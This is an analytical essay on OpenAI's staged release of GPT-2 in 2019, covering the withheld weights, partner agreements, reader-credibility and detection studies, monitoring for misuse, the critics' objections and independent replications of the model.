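# OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019: prudence about misuse or hype?

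## What did OpenAI withhold, and how did the staged release work?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns from a large body of writing to predict the next word of a text and can therefore also write text. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish it in full, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. AI researchers usually shared their trained models at the time, so the refusal attracted at least as much attention as the model. Over the next nine months OpenAI released four versions of increasing size, ending with the complete GPT-2. Some observers considered this sensible caution, while others considered it a publicity stunt. The argument matters beyond GPT-2 because developers of later, far stronger models have also had to decide what to release, when, and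 to whom.

### The model

The principle is short enough to write down. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that came out with the announcement, express the probability of a text x, made up of the symbols s₁ to sₙ, as a product:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

A symbol here is a word or a fragment of one, and each factor is the probability of one symbol given everything before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it learns, so that it assigns high probability to text people wrote. The same model can then generate text. The user supplies an opening, and the program computes the probabilities for the next symbol, draws one at random in proportion to them, adds it to the end and repeats. OpenAI often limited each draw to the 40 most likely symbols, which makes the text less varied.

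Little of this was new in February 2019. OpenAI had published a first GPT the year before, and GPT-2 had much the same design, with more than ten times as much training text and more than ten times as many parameters (1.5 billion). The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. To collect the text, Radford and colleagues followed links posted on the discussion site Reddit that had earned a score of at least three from other users, so people had in effect filtered the pages for them. After removing duplicates and all of Wikipedia, they had slightly over 8 million web pages, or 40 gigabytes of text. They trained models of four sizes and called only the largest GPT-2, though OpenAI soon used the name for all four.

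GPT-2's writing surprised people. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style and on the same subject for a page or more. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reprinted an example that began with a human-written report of the theft of a train carriage of nuclear material in Cincinnati. GPT-2 continued it as a news story, with a plausible railway line, an investigation by federal agencies and a quotation from a fictitious US Energy Secretary. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that every layperson he had talked to reacted with "stunned amazement". Howard, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, saw no real algorithmic leap in GPT-2. He still thought the demonstration mattered, because people tend to take a possibility seriously only after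 somebody has shown it to them.

GPT-2 also interested researchers because it could attempt tasks that nobody had trained it for. If a user put "TL;DR:" after a news article, for example, it produced something like a summary. It set records on seven of eight standard tests of next-word prediction without training on the texts those tests draw on. But Radford and colleagues called its performance on tasks such as summarization, without further training, far from usable. They found that it answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, that its summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article, and that its English-to-French translation was slightly worse than replacing each word from a dictionary.

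In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI also acknowledged that its staff had chosen the displayed samples by hand and that a good one usually took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects that the training text covered heavily, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*. The model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. It repeated itself, changed topic without warning and sometimes described fires burning under water. A success rate of one half is a bigger obstacle for someone who wants to send ten thousand messages without checking them than for someone who wants a single fake article and can throw the failures away.

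Fine-tuning could narrow that gap. It means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts so that it takes on their style or content. OpenAI had tried this with Amazon reviews, and the resulting model wrote product reviews for a requested star rating and category.

### The February announcement

On 14 February OpenAI released the paper, the smallest of the four models and the code for drawing samples from it. The small model had 124 million parameters, about 8% as many as the full model, and was no bigger than the GPT of 2018. OpenAI withheld the training text, the training code and the weights, or learned parameters, of the three larger models. The weights matter most because anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and pass it on without the developer, who cannot recall them. Without the weights, an outsider who wanted the full GPT-2 would have to collect similar text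 and pay to train the model again.

The company listed four misuses that it could imagine:

- misleading news articles
- impersonation of other people online
- automated abuse or faked content on social media
- automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money)

People already did all four of these things by hand, and OpenAI worried that a model would let them do so far more cheaply. It also listed beneficial uses, including writing assistants, better dialogue systems, translation and speech recognition.

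OpenAI also presented the decision as applying an existing policy. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, it had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and it now suggested that GPT-2 might be an early case. It pointed to biotechnology and computer security, where researchers had long debated how to publish work that others could use to cause harm.

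In its post, OpenAI called the decision "an experiment" and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also wrote that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it themselves. These admissions limit what one can fairly hold the company to. It expected only a delay from withholding the model, during which fewer organisations could reproduce and publish it and the field would have more time to discuss the consequences. Howard estimated that training such a model in a month would take about $50,000 of rented computing, perhaps twice that with the inevitable false starts, and that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to manage it. By June 2024, anyone could train a model of that class from scratch for around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

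OpenAI promised only to "further publicly discuss this strategy in six months". It gave no date or conditions for publishing a larger model.

### Four releases in nine months

In May 2019 OpenAI updated its February post with two "mechanisms" for publishing GPT-2 and, it hoped, later systems. The first, staged release, meant publishing a family of models step by step, with time between steps to study the effects. The second, partnership-based sharing, meant giving unreleased models to chosen research groups under a legal agreement.

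OpenAI explained its reasons for the staged release most fully in its own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), published in August and revised in November. The report starts from the observation that larger models write coherent text more reliably, which makes a small model a less risky test. The developer publishes it, watches what people do with it, and uses what it learns to decide about the next size up. Meanwhile, everyone else gets time to build defences and to grow more suspicious of what they read.

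| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Paper, sampling code |
| May | 355 million | just under a quarter | Samples from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | half | First version of the report, a template for sharing agreements |
| November | 1.5 billion | all | A stronger detector, revised report |

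The parameter counts that early posts give for the first three model sizes (117, 345 and 762 million) were mistakes, according to the notes in OpenAI's *gpt-2* code repository.

For the May release, OpenAI said it had considered how easily various users could get coherent text from each size of model and how much human work this still required. It also considered evidence of actual use, experts' guesses about uses that nobody could observe, and proofs of concept such as the review generator. Other factors were demand for the model for good purposes, the views of outside experts and affected groups, and how likely others were to build and publish something similar soon, and when. This last factor mattered a good deal in May. OpenAI judged the 355-million model riskier than the small one but substantially less risky than the full one, and it believed that many actors could already train a system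 of about that ability, so withholding it would have achieved little.

The list is a good account of what a careful developer should consider, but it gives little guidance for deciding on a release, because OpenAI attached no weights or thresholds to the factors and said it remained uncertain about several of them. Nobody outside the company could have used the list to predict when the next model would appear.

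In August, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model and gave a more definite timeline for the full version. It planned to release that "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the new model changed its mind. By then it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It still had reasons to hesitate, because early results suggested that readers found the model's text convincing and that software could not detect it reliably enough.

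OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, the date of ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019). OpenAI explained that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, that readers found the full model's text only marginally more credible than that of the previous size, and that publishing the weights would help people working on detection. Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its staged plan to give the field a complete test case to look back on. Because those larger models were already public, the delay from August to November probably did little to protect people, and by then it was useful mostly as a demonstration of staged release.

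### What the partners agreed to

Some researchers got access to the larger models before the public did. OpenAI mentioned partners "in the AI and security communities" in May and named four institutions in August. Cornell University studied how susceptible readers are to machine-written disinformation. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon worked on "bias probes", inputs designed to bring out a model's prejudices. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. Each partner received the model under a non-commercial agreement, a secure interface for drawing samples from it, or both.

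Solaiman and colleagues published a summary of the agreement. A partner paid nothing and could use the model only for approved purposes, specified in an annex for each institution. It could not share the model or use it commercially. It had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks and submit a written report at the end of the evaluation period. It also had to send OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. It could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The partner had unlimited liability, while OpenAI's was "significantly limited".

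The consent clause matters because these partners supplied much of the outside evidence on which OpenAI said it based its later decisions. A company that can block publication of findings about its own product has a conflict of interest, even if it never uses the power. The restriction to safety grounds narrows the power considerably, but "safety" could cover a great deal in a study of how extremists might exploit a model, and the summary mentions no outside party to settle a dispute.

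OpenAI also had to negotiate each agreement at length, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard form would suit everyone. They proposed vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms. They also noted that each added partner raises the chance of a leak or a hack, and that private sharing can leave researchers with little computing power further behind.

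### When staging became the plan

In the November post, OpenAI wrote that it had "continued with our original staged release plan". According to Solaiman and colleagues, OpenAI chose staged release from the start, in February, instead of publishing the full model at once.

The February text does not support this. The February part of the post neither uses the term "staged release" nor mentions a series of larger models to come. OpenAI has since added to the page, but Howard quoted the central passages on 15 February and The Next Web quoted them again shortly afterwards, including the sentence about six months, and their quotations match the current wording. OpenAI was just as noncommittal in the notes that accompanied the first public code, where it wrote that it had released only the small version "for now" and that "we are still considering release of the larger models". Outside accounts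 from the period place the change in May. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that the company "revised its stance" that month, and *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also dates the announcement of the stages to the May update.

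OpenAI's wording can be read charitably. "For now" allowed for a later release, staff may have had further releases in mind without wanting to promise them, and "original" in November could refer to the plan as it stood in May or August. OpenAI was also taking advice in the meantime. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes a dinner that OpenAI co-hosted in early March with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and research groups, where the guests discussed whether review before publication could work. Most likely, OpenAI withheld the model first and worked out the stages over the following three months. That would not be a fault in something announced as an experiment, but it would make the nine-month sequence weak evidence of how much OpenAI had thought through on 14 February.

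## How dangerous was GPT-2?

GPT-2 could write text that many readers believed and that software could not reliably identify. How much harm this could do is less clear, because OpenAI and its partners mostly asked people what they thought of the text and seldom tested whether it changed what they believed or did. OpenAI found no large-scale harmful use of GPT-2 in 2019. The most striking demonstration of a misuse came from a student who needed only the smallest model.

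### What readers believed

In the summer of 2019, Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and Miles McCain, a privacy advocate, ran the first study of whether readers found GPT-2's writing credible. They gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a New York Times article about North Korea's protest over the seizure of one of its cargo ships and let it write the rest. People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, read either the real article or one of GPT-2's versions. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group found the synthetic article credible, compared with 83% for the real one.

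That 72% came from one of three groups that read synthetic articles, according to Kreps and McCain's account, reprinted in Majalla's *Not Your Father's Bots*. The methodological *Appendix* (2020) to their later journal article describes a first round with the same design and 125 people per group, and the matching stories it prints came from the 355-million-parameter model. So the figure very probably describes a model that anyone had been able to download since May. Solaiman and colleagues put the overall figure for that model at about 66%. They put the two larger models at around 75% and called them statistically similar to the real article.

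Kreps and McCain had also picked the stories by hand. From each batch of 20 or 25 they kept the best two to four, judging by grammar, factual accuracy and whether the story stayed on its subject. One rejected story drifted from North Korea into a recipe for Easter cake. But the selection was not very strict. One story explains "DPRK" as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. The *Appendix* mentions it as an example of what to filter out, yet also prints it among the stories that people read. In another printed story, an ambassador talks about "legitimate game-show celebrations". Majorities in every group in the first round still called their article credible, so the word cannot have meant very much to them. Each story also opened with real sentences from the Times, which probably made it more believable.

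Hand-picking makes sense as a test of what a patient propagandist could do with GPT-2. In October Kreps and McCain tested mass production, with nobody choosing the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and a short script removed advertisements, newsletter sign-ups and unfinished endings. For each model, about 200 people each read a different story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

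| Parameters | Mean credibility | Gain over the size below |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

A score of 6.91 is equivalent to just under 3 on each of the four-point questions, where 3 meant "somewhat". Many readers complained that they couldn't follow the story's logic, and some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written it. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded from this that the scores differ so little between models because accuracy, which is higher in the larger models, matters less to readers than believability.

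The studies have some serious limits. Every story in both was generated from the opening of the same article, so the results cover only one subject, and a remote one that few readers could check against their own knowledge. The October sample was also unrepresentative, since around 60% had a college degree, about twice the share in the US population, and half were Democrats. Kreps and McCain thought that better-educated readers would be harder to fool. If they were right, the scores are too low for the general public. The October study also included no real article, so we can't tell how far 6.91 is below the score ordinary journalism would get.

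*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported both studies and a third. The article discloses that Brundage worked at OpenAI and had co-written its report on the release. For the third study, the full model continued the first sentences of Huffington Post, Associated Press and Fox News stories about migrants. Readers' party affected which stories they found credible, but the stories did little to change their views on immigration policy. Whatever they had read, Republicans supported a border wall and Democrats opposed it.

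This is the most reassuring of the three results and, in my view, the most relevant, since the worry about disinformation was about its effects. But the survey was taken right after people read a single article, so it would miss two effects that Kreps and McCain described in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*. They argued that Russia's campaign around the 2016 election had aimed to entrench people's existing attitudes, and that a propagandist might also produce so much noise that citizens stop listening.

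### A small step after a larger one

OpenAI counted the small gain over the 774-million-parameter model as a reason to release the full one. This reasoning has some merit, because once the smaller model was public, withholding the larger one could prevent only the additional harm it made possible.

But the scores are weak evidence that the additional harm was small. The gain of 0.19 was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it to be with more respondents. A rough calculation from the reliability figures in the *Appendix* gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.6. The full model could therefore have been no more convincing than its predecessor, or its lead could have been nearly as large as the 774-million model's lead over the one before.

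The larger measured jump, 0.65 points, came with the 774-million model, which OpenAI had released in August, before people took the automated survey on 16 and 17 October. OpenAI did have the hand-picked results in August. The *Appendix* gives two dates for Kreps and McCain's test of the 774-million model, 10 August in a table and 9 September in the text. The earlier date fits better because the August version of OpenAI's report already includes the result. OpenAI wrote at the time that such findings made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", but it released the model anyway. It had no reader studies from Cornell when it made its February and May decisions, since the earliest date in the *Appendix* is 1 July.

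This reasoning could also justify releasing every later model, however convincing, as long as each was only slightly more convincing than the last. A developer could avoid this by comparing each model with the situation before the first release, or by deciding in advance how convincing is too convincing, but OpenAI had set no such limit.

### Could software catch it?

If platforms could filter out synthetic text, it would matter less that readers believed it. OpenAI's first detector, published in May, used only the frequency of words and pairs of words. It was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the full one, compared with 50% for guessing. When OpenAI limited GPT-2 to the 40 most likely symbols at each step, the figures rose to 97% and 93%. Other researchers found that this kind of restriction made the text harder for people to recognise, so a forger who used it to fool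 readers would make the text easier for software to detect.

The detector OpenAI released in November was much better. OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model suited to analysing text rather than writing it, and reached about 95% accuracy at detecting text from the full GPT-2. The test used passages of roughly 360 words, half from web pages and half from GPT-2. Shorter passages were harder, and accuracy passed 90% only at around 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts. Accuracy also depended on the sampling method used to choose each word. A detector trained on one method could do no better than chance on another, although training on the hardest kind of sample largely solved this. Since OpenAI published the detector, a forger could test text against it before posting.

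In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. An illustration with invented numbers shows why 95% is so far from enough. Suppose a platform checks a million posts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are synthetic. A detector with 5% errors in both directions correctly flags 9,500 synthetic posts, but it also flags 49,500 posts that people wrote, so five out of six accusations are false. With 0.1% errors it flags 9,990 synthetic posts and 990 human ones, and about nine in ten accusations are true. More generally, if p is the share of posts that are synthetic, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human posts that it flags by mistake, then

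share of flags that are correct = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on f. OpenAI concluded that platforms would have to combine detection with human judgement and metadata, such as how quickly an account writes or how many accounts share an IP address. Metadata does not depend on how well the text reads, and platforms already used it against spam and propaganda written by people.

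Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on writings from four extremist ideologies and checked whether each resulting model kept to the vocabulary and themes of its source. The models mostly did, though one white supremacist text attacked Christianity for several lines, and the published sample from the anarchist model reads like a newspaper column about income inequality. The researchers then ran the texts through Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. In a small sample, it mistook most of the fine-tuned texts for human writing.

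Grover hardly ever mistook human writing for machine text, however. The Middlebury researchers pointed out that if such a detector flags even one or two percent of a network's posts, analysts have good reason to suspect a language model. Investigating a network is easier than judging a single post, and the calculation about a million posts applies only to judging single posts.

The Middlebury study showed that GPT-2 could imitate extremist writing, but the researchers had yet to survey readers about whether the texts were convincing. Extremist groups also already had people to write their propaganda. The researchers worried mostly about volume, since a group that wants to swamp the comments under a video may not care much about the quality of each one.

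### Looking for misusers

OpenAI also tried to find out whether anybody was misusing GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible culprits into three tiers: people with little skill or money, people who could program a product such as a spam tool, and well-funded professional groups, including those that work for states. OpenAI monitored forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements.

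OpenAI found people discussing misuse, including a few who announced plans, but no sign that any of them had carried out those plans. They seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed their interest to the press coverage of GPT-2. If so, its own February warning had helped draw the attention of the people it was worried about. By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for either, and no actual cases.

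I give this evidence moderate weight for the lower two tiers and almost none for the third. A state agency has no reason to discuss its plans on a public forum. OpenAI acknowledged that such groups were difficult to monitor and that it could not devote significant resources to them, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. It also kept its monitoring methods secret so that its targets would not move elsewhere. That was sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how thorough the search was. When OpenAI cited the lack of strong evidence of misuse in November, the largest public model had been available for less than three months.

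### Did the forecast come true?

While OpenAI was preparing to release the final version of GPT-2, Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard student, showed what the first version could do. US federal agencies must invite public comments on proposed rules and consider the relevant ones. Weiss had been studying how advocacy groups influence policy, and he wanted agencies to understand how open this process was to manipulation, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020). He targeted a consultation on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

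In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss describes fine-tuning the 124-million-parameter model on earlier public comments, using free code someone else had published. Between 26 and 30 October 2019, his program submitted 1,001 comments, 55.3% of the 1,810 that the website received. He then withdrew them. He also asked 108 people on Mechanical Turk, after some training on easier examples, to tell his comments from other submissions. They classified the synthetic ones correctly 49.63% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

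Flooding a consultation was possible without a language model. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on internet regulation, the great majority produced by programs that swapped synonyms into templates. Analysts could recognise those comments by their shared structure, and an agency may disregard duplicates, but Weiss's comments had no common template. The weakness was partly in the website, and Weiss recommended an easy remedy, CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

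His experiment poses a problem for staged release, which treated the small model as the safe one to publish first, because that model was good enough to write a short comment on a familiar policy question. Although larger models can generally sustain a long news article better, size is a poor guide to the risk in a task that needs only a paragraph.

That was a demonstration, though, and the man who ran it cleaned up afterwards. In June 2024, Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later joined its competitor Anthropic, revisited OpenAI's February 2019 list of misuses in his newsletter *Import AI*. He wrote that "everything we listed here happened", but mostly with significantly better systems that came out much later, and with less serious effects so far than OpenAI had expected. He thought the most disruptive use had been mass-producing low-grade web content to earn money, which OpenAI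 had not listed.

Clark's explanation is that OpenAI had imagined an evil version of itself, with the same skills and resources. Few such organisations exist, and in his view misuse became common only when chat services made the technology easy for everyone to use. He also conceded that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to support each misuse it listed. It had warned of impersonation, for example, without testing it, whereas the study of news articles provided some evidence. Clark used this experience to argue against strict regulation based on forecasts, which is a reason for some caution about his account. But he is fairly credible on this point because he was criticising his own earlier judgement.

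Later reports from AI developers fit his description. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described covert political campaigns that had used their chat models to write posts and comments for fake accounts. Most of these campaigns seem to have reached few real people. The companies can see only what happens on their own services, so they would miss a campaign that ran a downloaded model on its own computers. The writing itself has improved. In an experiment reported in *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* (Dolan, 2026), people preferred AI models' answers to the ones politicians had actually given. None of this is harm done by GPT-2, which these models had long since replaced.

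OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for before releasing a model, included persuasion when the company first published it in 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. The revised framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a model could do the kind of harm OpenAI feared in 2019 while falling far short of that scale.

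## What did critics object to, and how good were the replies?

Most of the reader studies and detection tests came months after the announcement. In February 2019 outside researchers had only a blog post, a paper, some samples and the smallest model to go on, and many were scornful. Vincent (2019) reported for The Verge that some joked they too had made an amazing breakthrough in the lab that was too dangerous to share. Critics also raised serious objections, including that OpenAI wanted publicity, that it had not shown the danger, that others would soon rebuild the model anyway, and that secrecy would harm both research and defences against misuse.

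### Was it a publicity stunt?

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" on Twitter and accused OpenAI of using danger as clickbait. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, called it a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat.

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning academic, made a more careful version of the charge on his blog. He found it plausible that OpenAI's staff were worried, but he thought GPT-2 was an ordinary advance that any of dozens of laboratories might have produced within a month or two. He also saw a pattern in how OpenAI presented its work. For example, it had once won coverage in the New York Times for the unsurprising finding that a program trained towards the wrong objective learns unwanted behaviour. The big stories about GPT-2 had appeared at the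 same time as OpenAI's post, so he inferred that the company had arranged this. Lipton also blamed newsrooms, where overworked journalists rely on the blogs of famous laboratories for material.

He was right about the arrangement. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists under an embargo, a common agreement not to publish before a set time. According to The Next Web, half of the email was about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such models. The Next Web considered these separate stories and concluded that OpenAI had "manipulated the press" by combining them, intentionally or not. A few journalists also got to use the full model, but Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that he knew of no researcher who had.

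The phrase "too dangerous to release" spread through this coverage. It does not appear in OpenAI's post, where the company cites "concerns about malicious applications" and says it is unsure about the decision. The next day the Independent published Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, although in the article Cockburn says only that OpenAI was worried about misuse. Wired called the model too dangerous to make public. The headlines had some basis, since a laboratory that withholds a model for fear of misuse does think that releasing it may be too risky. But the headline writers left out OpenAI's doubt and presented a worry about a whole class of present and future systems as a judgment about GPT-2 alone. Miles Brundage, a research scientist at OpenAI, told Vincent that the company "should have been more precise on that distinction".

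OpenAI stood to gain from the attention. Its post ends by telling readers excited about language models that "we're hiring". Lowe, in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, pointed out that the publicity probably also brought OpenAI, a non-profit, more donations. Lowe had interned at OpenAI in 2017 and believed the people he knew there were sincere, but he admitted that outsiders had to take the company's word for it.

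The concern also appears to predate the press campaign. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had predicted that it would publish less for safety reasons, and some of its staff had contributed that year to a report that discussed whether researchers should delay publishing some findings. The company also kept its promise to discuss the strategy again in six months, and published a long report. None of this rules out a commercial motive, because a company that wants a reputation for safety would have reason to do all of it.

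The interview with three of OpenAI's policy staff on release day is more revealing, since they did not yet have much criticism to answer. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, Jack Clark, the policy director, compared GPT-2 to a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil. He said most manufacturers would not "lead their press strategy" with the leak, and OpenAI had done roughly that. He knew journalists thought the risks of AI got too little coverage, and he hoped that giving them a way to write about the subject would improve the discussion. Amanda Askell defended the decision as honest because OpenAI had told people what it was withholding and why. Brundage said other developers had kept models back before, but OpenAI was doing it openly to establish a norm.

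Toby Shevlane later interviewed OpenAI staff for his doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*. A senior employee he calls Cameron remembers people telling him not to release the model before the US elections of November 2018. That winter Cameron sent colleagues fake news about Brexit that GPT-2 had written, and they became more alarmed. But he also called the decision partly "a symbolic thing", a chance to depart from the usual practice. In January 2019 a Google blog post mentioned that models might generate long, realistic articles, and Cameron and others at OpenAI wanted to shape the discussion before Google or anyone else did. These are the memories of a participant with an interest in how the story came out, though he was frank about the less flattering parts.

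OpenAI clearly wanted attention and planned for it, but there is little sign that it invented the danger to get publicity. Most likely its staff were worried about misuse and also wanted to make a point about how AI researchers publish, which required an audience.

The critics have a better case about the effect on the press, whatever OpenAI's motive. Brundage said that OpenAI had told journalists the model sometimes broke down and had hoped they would notice this themselves, but they did so less than expected. But OpenAI should have expected alarming headlines after offering journalists a story about danger.

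### A danger that outsiders could not check

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to how OpenAI had withheld the model but took no position on whether it should have. EFF said that OpenAI had published a bulleted list of possible harms without "any semblance of a rigorous risk assessment", and that independent researchers could not study those harms without the model. EFF also doubted that any single organisation could judge the ethics of its own work objectively, and wanted OpenAI to give academics full access.

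Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, doubted the harms themselves. He told Vincent that poor writing rarely held back fake news, much of which people made by copying and pasting other stories. Spam filters also relied on metadata, so fluent text alone would not get past them. He thought OpenAI had not spent enough time proving that the model was dangerous.

Brundage replied that OpenAI had consulted outside experts and that its argument was about increasingly capable text generators in general. In its February post, OpenAI did thank eleven people, some from outside the company, for commenting on drafts, but that is different from testing a model.

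Outsiders could at least check the quality of GPT-2's writing. OpenAI had published hundreds of unselected samples and said how many tries each displayed story had taken. Lowe considered this disclosure up to the normal standard of the field. The critic Hugh Zhang first cited the raw samples as evidence of incoherence, but had to correct his article because he had linked to the wrong page. The right samples were much closer to the hand-picked ones.

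OpenAI had barely tested whether such text would help a spammer or a propagandist, so EFF's objection was correct in February. The partners' studies later supplied some of the missing evidence, but EFF had asked for open access, and the partners worked under agreements that let OpenAI block publication on safety grounds.

EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of the decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, this means telling the maker of a faulty program about the fault and keeping it secret until the maker has repaired it. With GPT-2 there was no maker to tell and no repair to wait for, and OpenAI had given no date for a full release. Howard found the comparison more useful, because a delay at least gives people time to prepare. EFF went too far in claiming that no period of secrecy could reduce the risk, since platforms and researchers could use the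 time to build detectors. But it had identified a real difficulty, because without a repair to mark the end of the delay, nobody could say when society was ready for GPT-2.

### Could others simply rebuild it?

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced on 6 June 2019 that he had reproduced the full GPT-2. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. According to Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he had never worked with this type of model. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google gave him free computing power through a research programme, which he later estimated was worth about $43,000.

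Leahy told Shevlane that he had taken OpenAI for a large organisation hoarding information. The mystery around GPT-2 had also attracted him, because "it was much cooler to do something scary". So in his case, withholding the model helped to provoke the copy. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), in *Pretrained AI Models*, suggest this happens generally, because knowing that something can be done often spurs people more than a detailed description of how to do it. They worked at Salesforce, a software company that released a rival model that year.

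Leahy emailed OpenAI when he made his announcement, and by the next day he was talking to Clark and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark told him more about possible misuse and about Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took this seriously but still leaned towards publishing.

Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, then changed Leahy's mind with a different argument. Shlegeris thought that releasing this model would do little direct harm. But he wanted developers of far more dangerous systems to be able to take their time without ridicule or pressure from competitors, and he saw OpenAI's caution as an early step towards making that the norm. Leahy did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm, and on 13 June he announced that he would not release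 the model.

The model also turned out to be poor. Perplexity, a standard measure, is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each next word, so lower is better. In his *Addendum*, Leahy gives a perplexity of 43.8 on a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 18.7 for GPT-2. On a test that requires following a long passage, the scores were 109.5 and 8.6. He thought his model wrote no better than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. His restraint therefore protected nobody directly, though he feared that someone could have used the model as a shortcut to a better one.

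In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, worked with colleagues to publish the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* put the cost of training it at about $50,000 of cloud computing. According to Shevlane, the model scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million version. The whole project used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, most of it wasted, because the students trained ten models and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000.

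He also explained that Google was generous because training such models was easiest on its own chips at the time, and it wanted research that showed this. Google's team asked the students to release their model quietly.

By then several organisations had models of GPT-2's size or larger:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced in 2019 | Were the full weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | about 1.5 billion | May | On request at first, public from September |
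| Leahy's copy | Connor Leahy | 1.5 billion | June | No |
| Megatron | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | August | No, only the code |
| OpenGPT-2 | Brown University students | 1.5 billion | August | Yes |
| CTRL | Salesforce | 1.6 billion | September | Yes |

CTRL let users choose a style, including that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. This undercut the argument that models like GPT-2 were too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda.

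All this shows that OpenAI could not keep GPT-2 out of circulation, but OpenAI never claimed it could. In February it had hoped only to limit who rebuilt the model first and to gain time for discussion. By that standard it did fairly well. Shevlane estimates that people with bad intentions had to wait four to seven months before they could download a comparable model, and he calls the staged release "a partial success". Lipton had expected equivalent work within a month or two.

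Other developers' restraint caused part of the delay. By August, none of the groups that had told OpenAI about their replications had published a full-size model. Hugging Face, a start-up, said it would not release a larger version before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought OpenAI exaggerated the risk of fake news but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect. According to Cameron, Nvidia withheld Megatron's weights to avoid bad publicity.

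Anandkumar and Howard both pointed out that a government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay to train its own model. Staged release therefore offered hardly any protection against states, which OpenAI had most reason to fear, though it did keep the full GPT-2 from people with little money or skill for about half a year.

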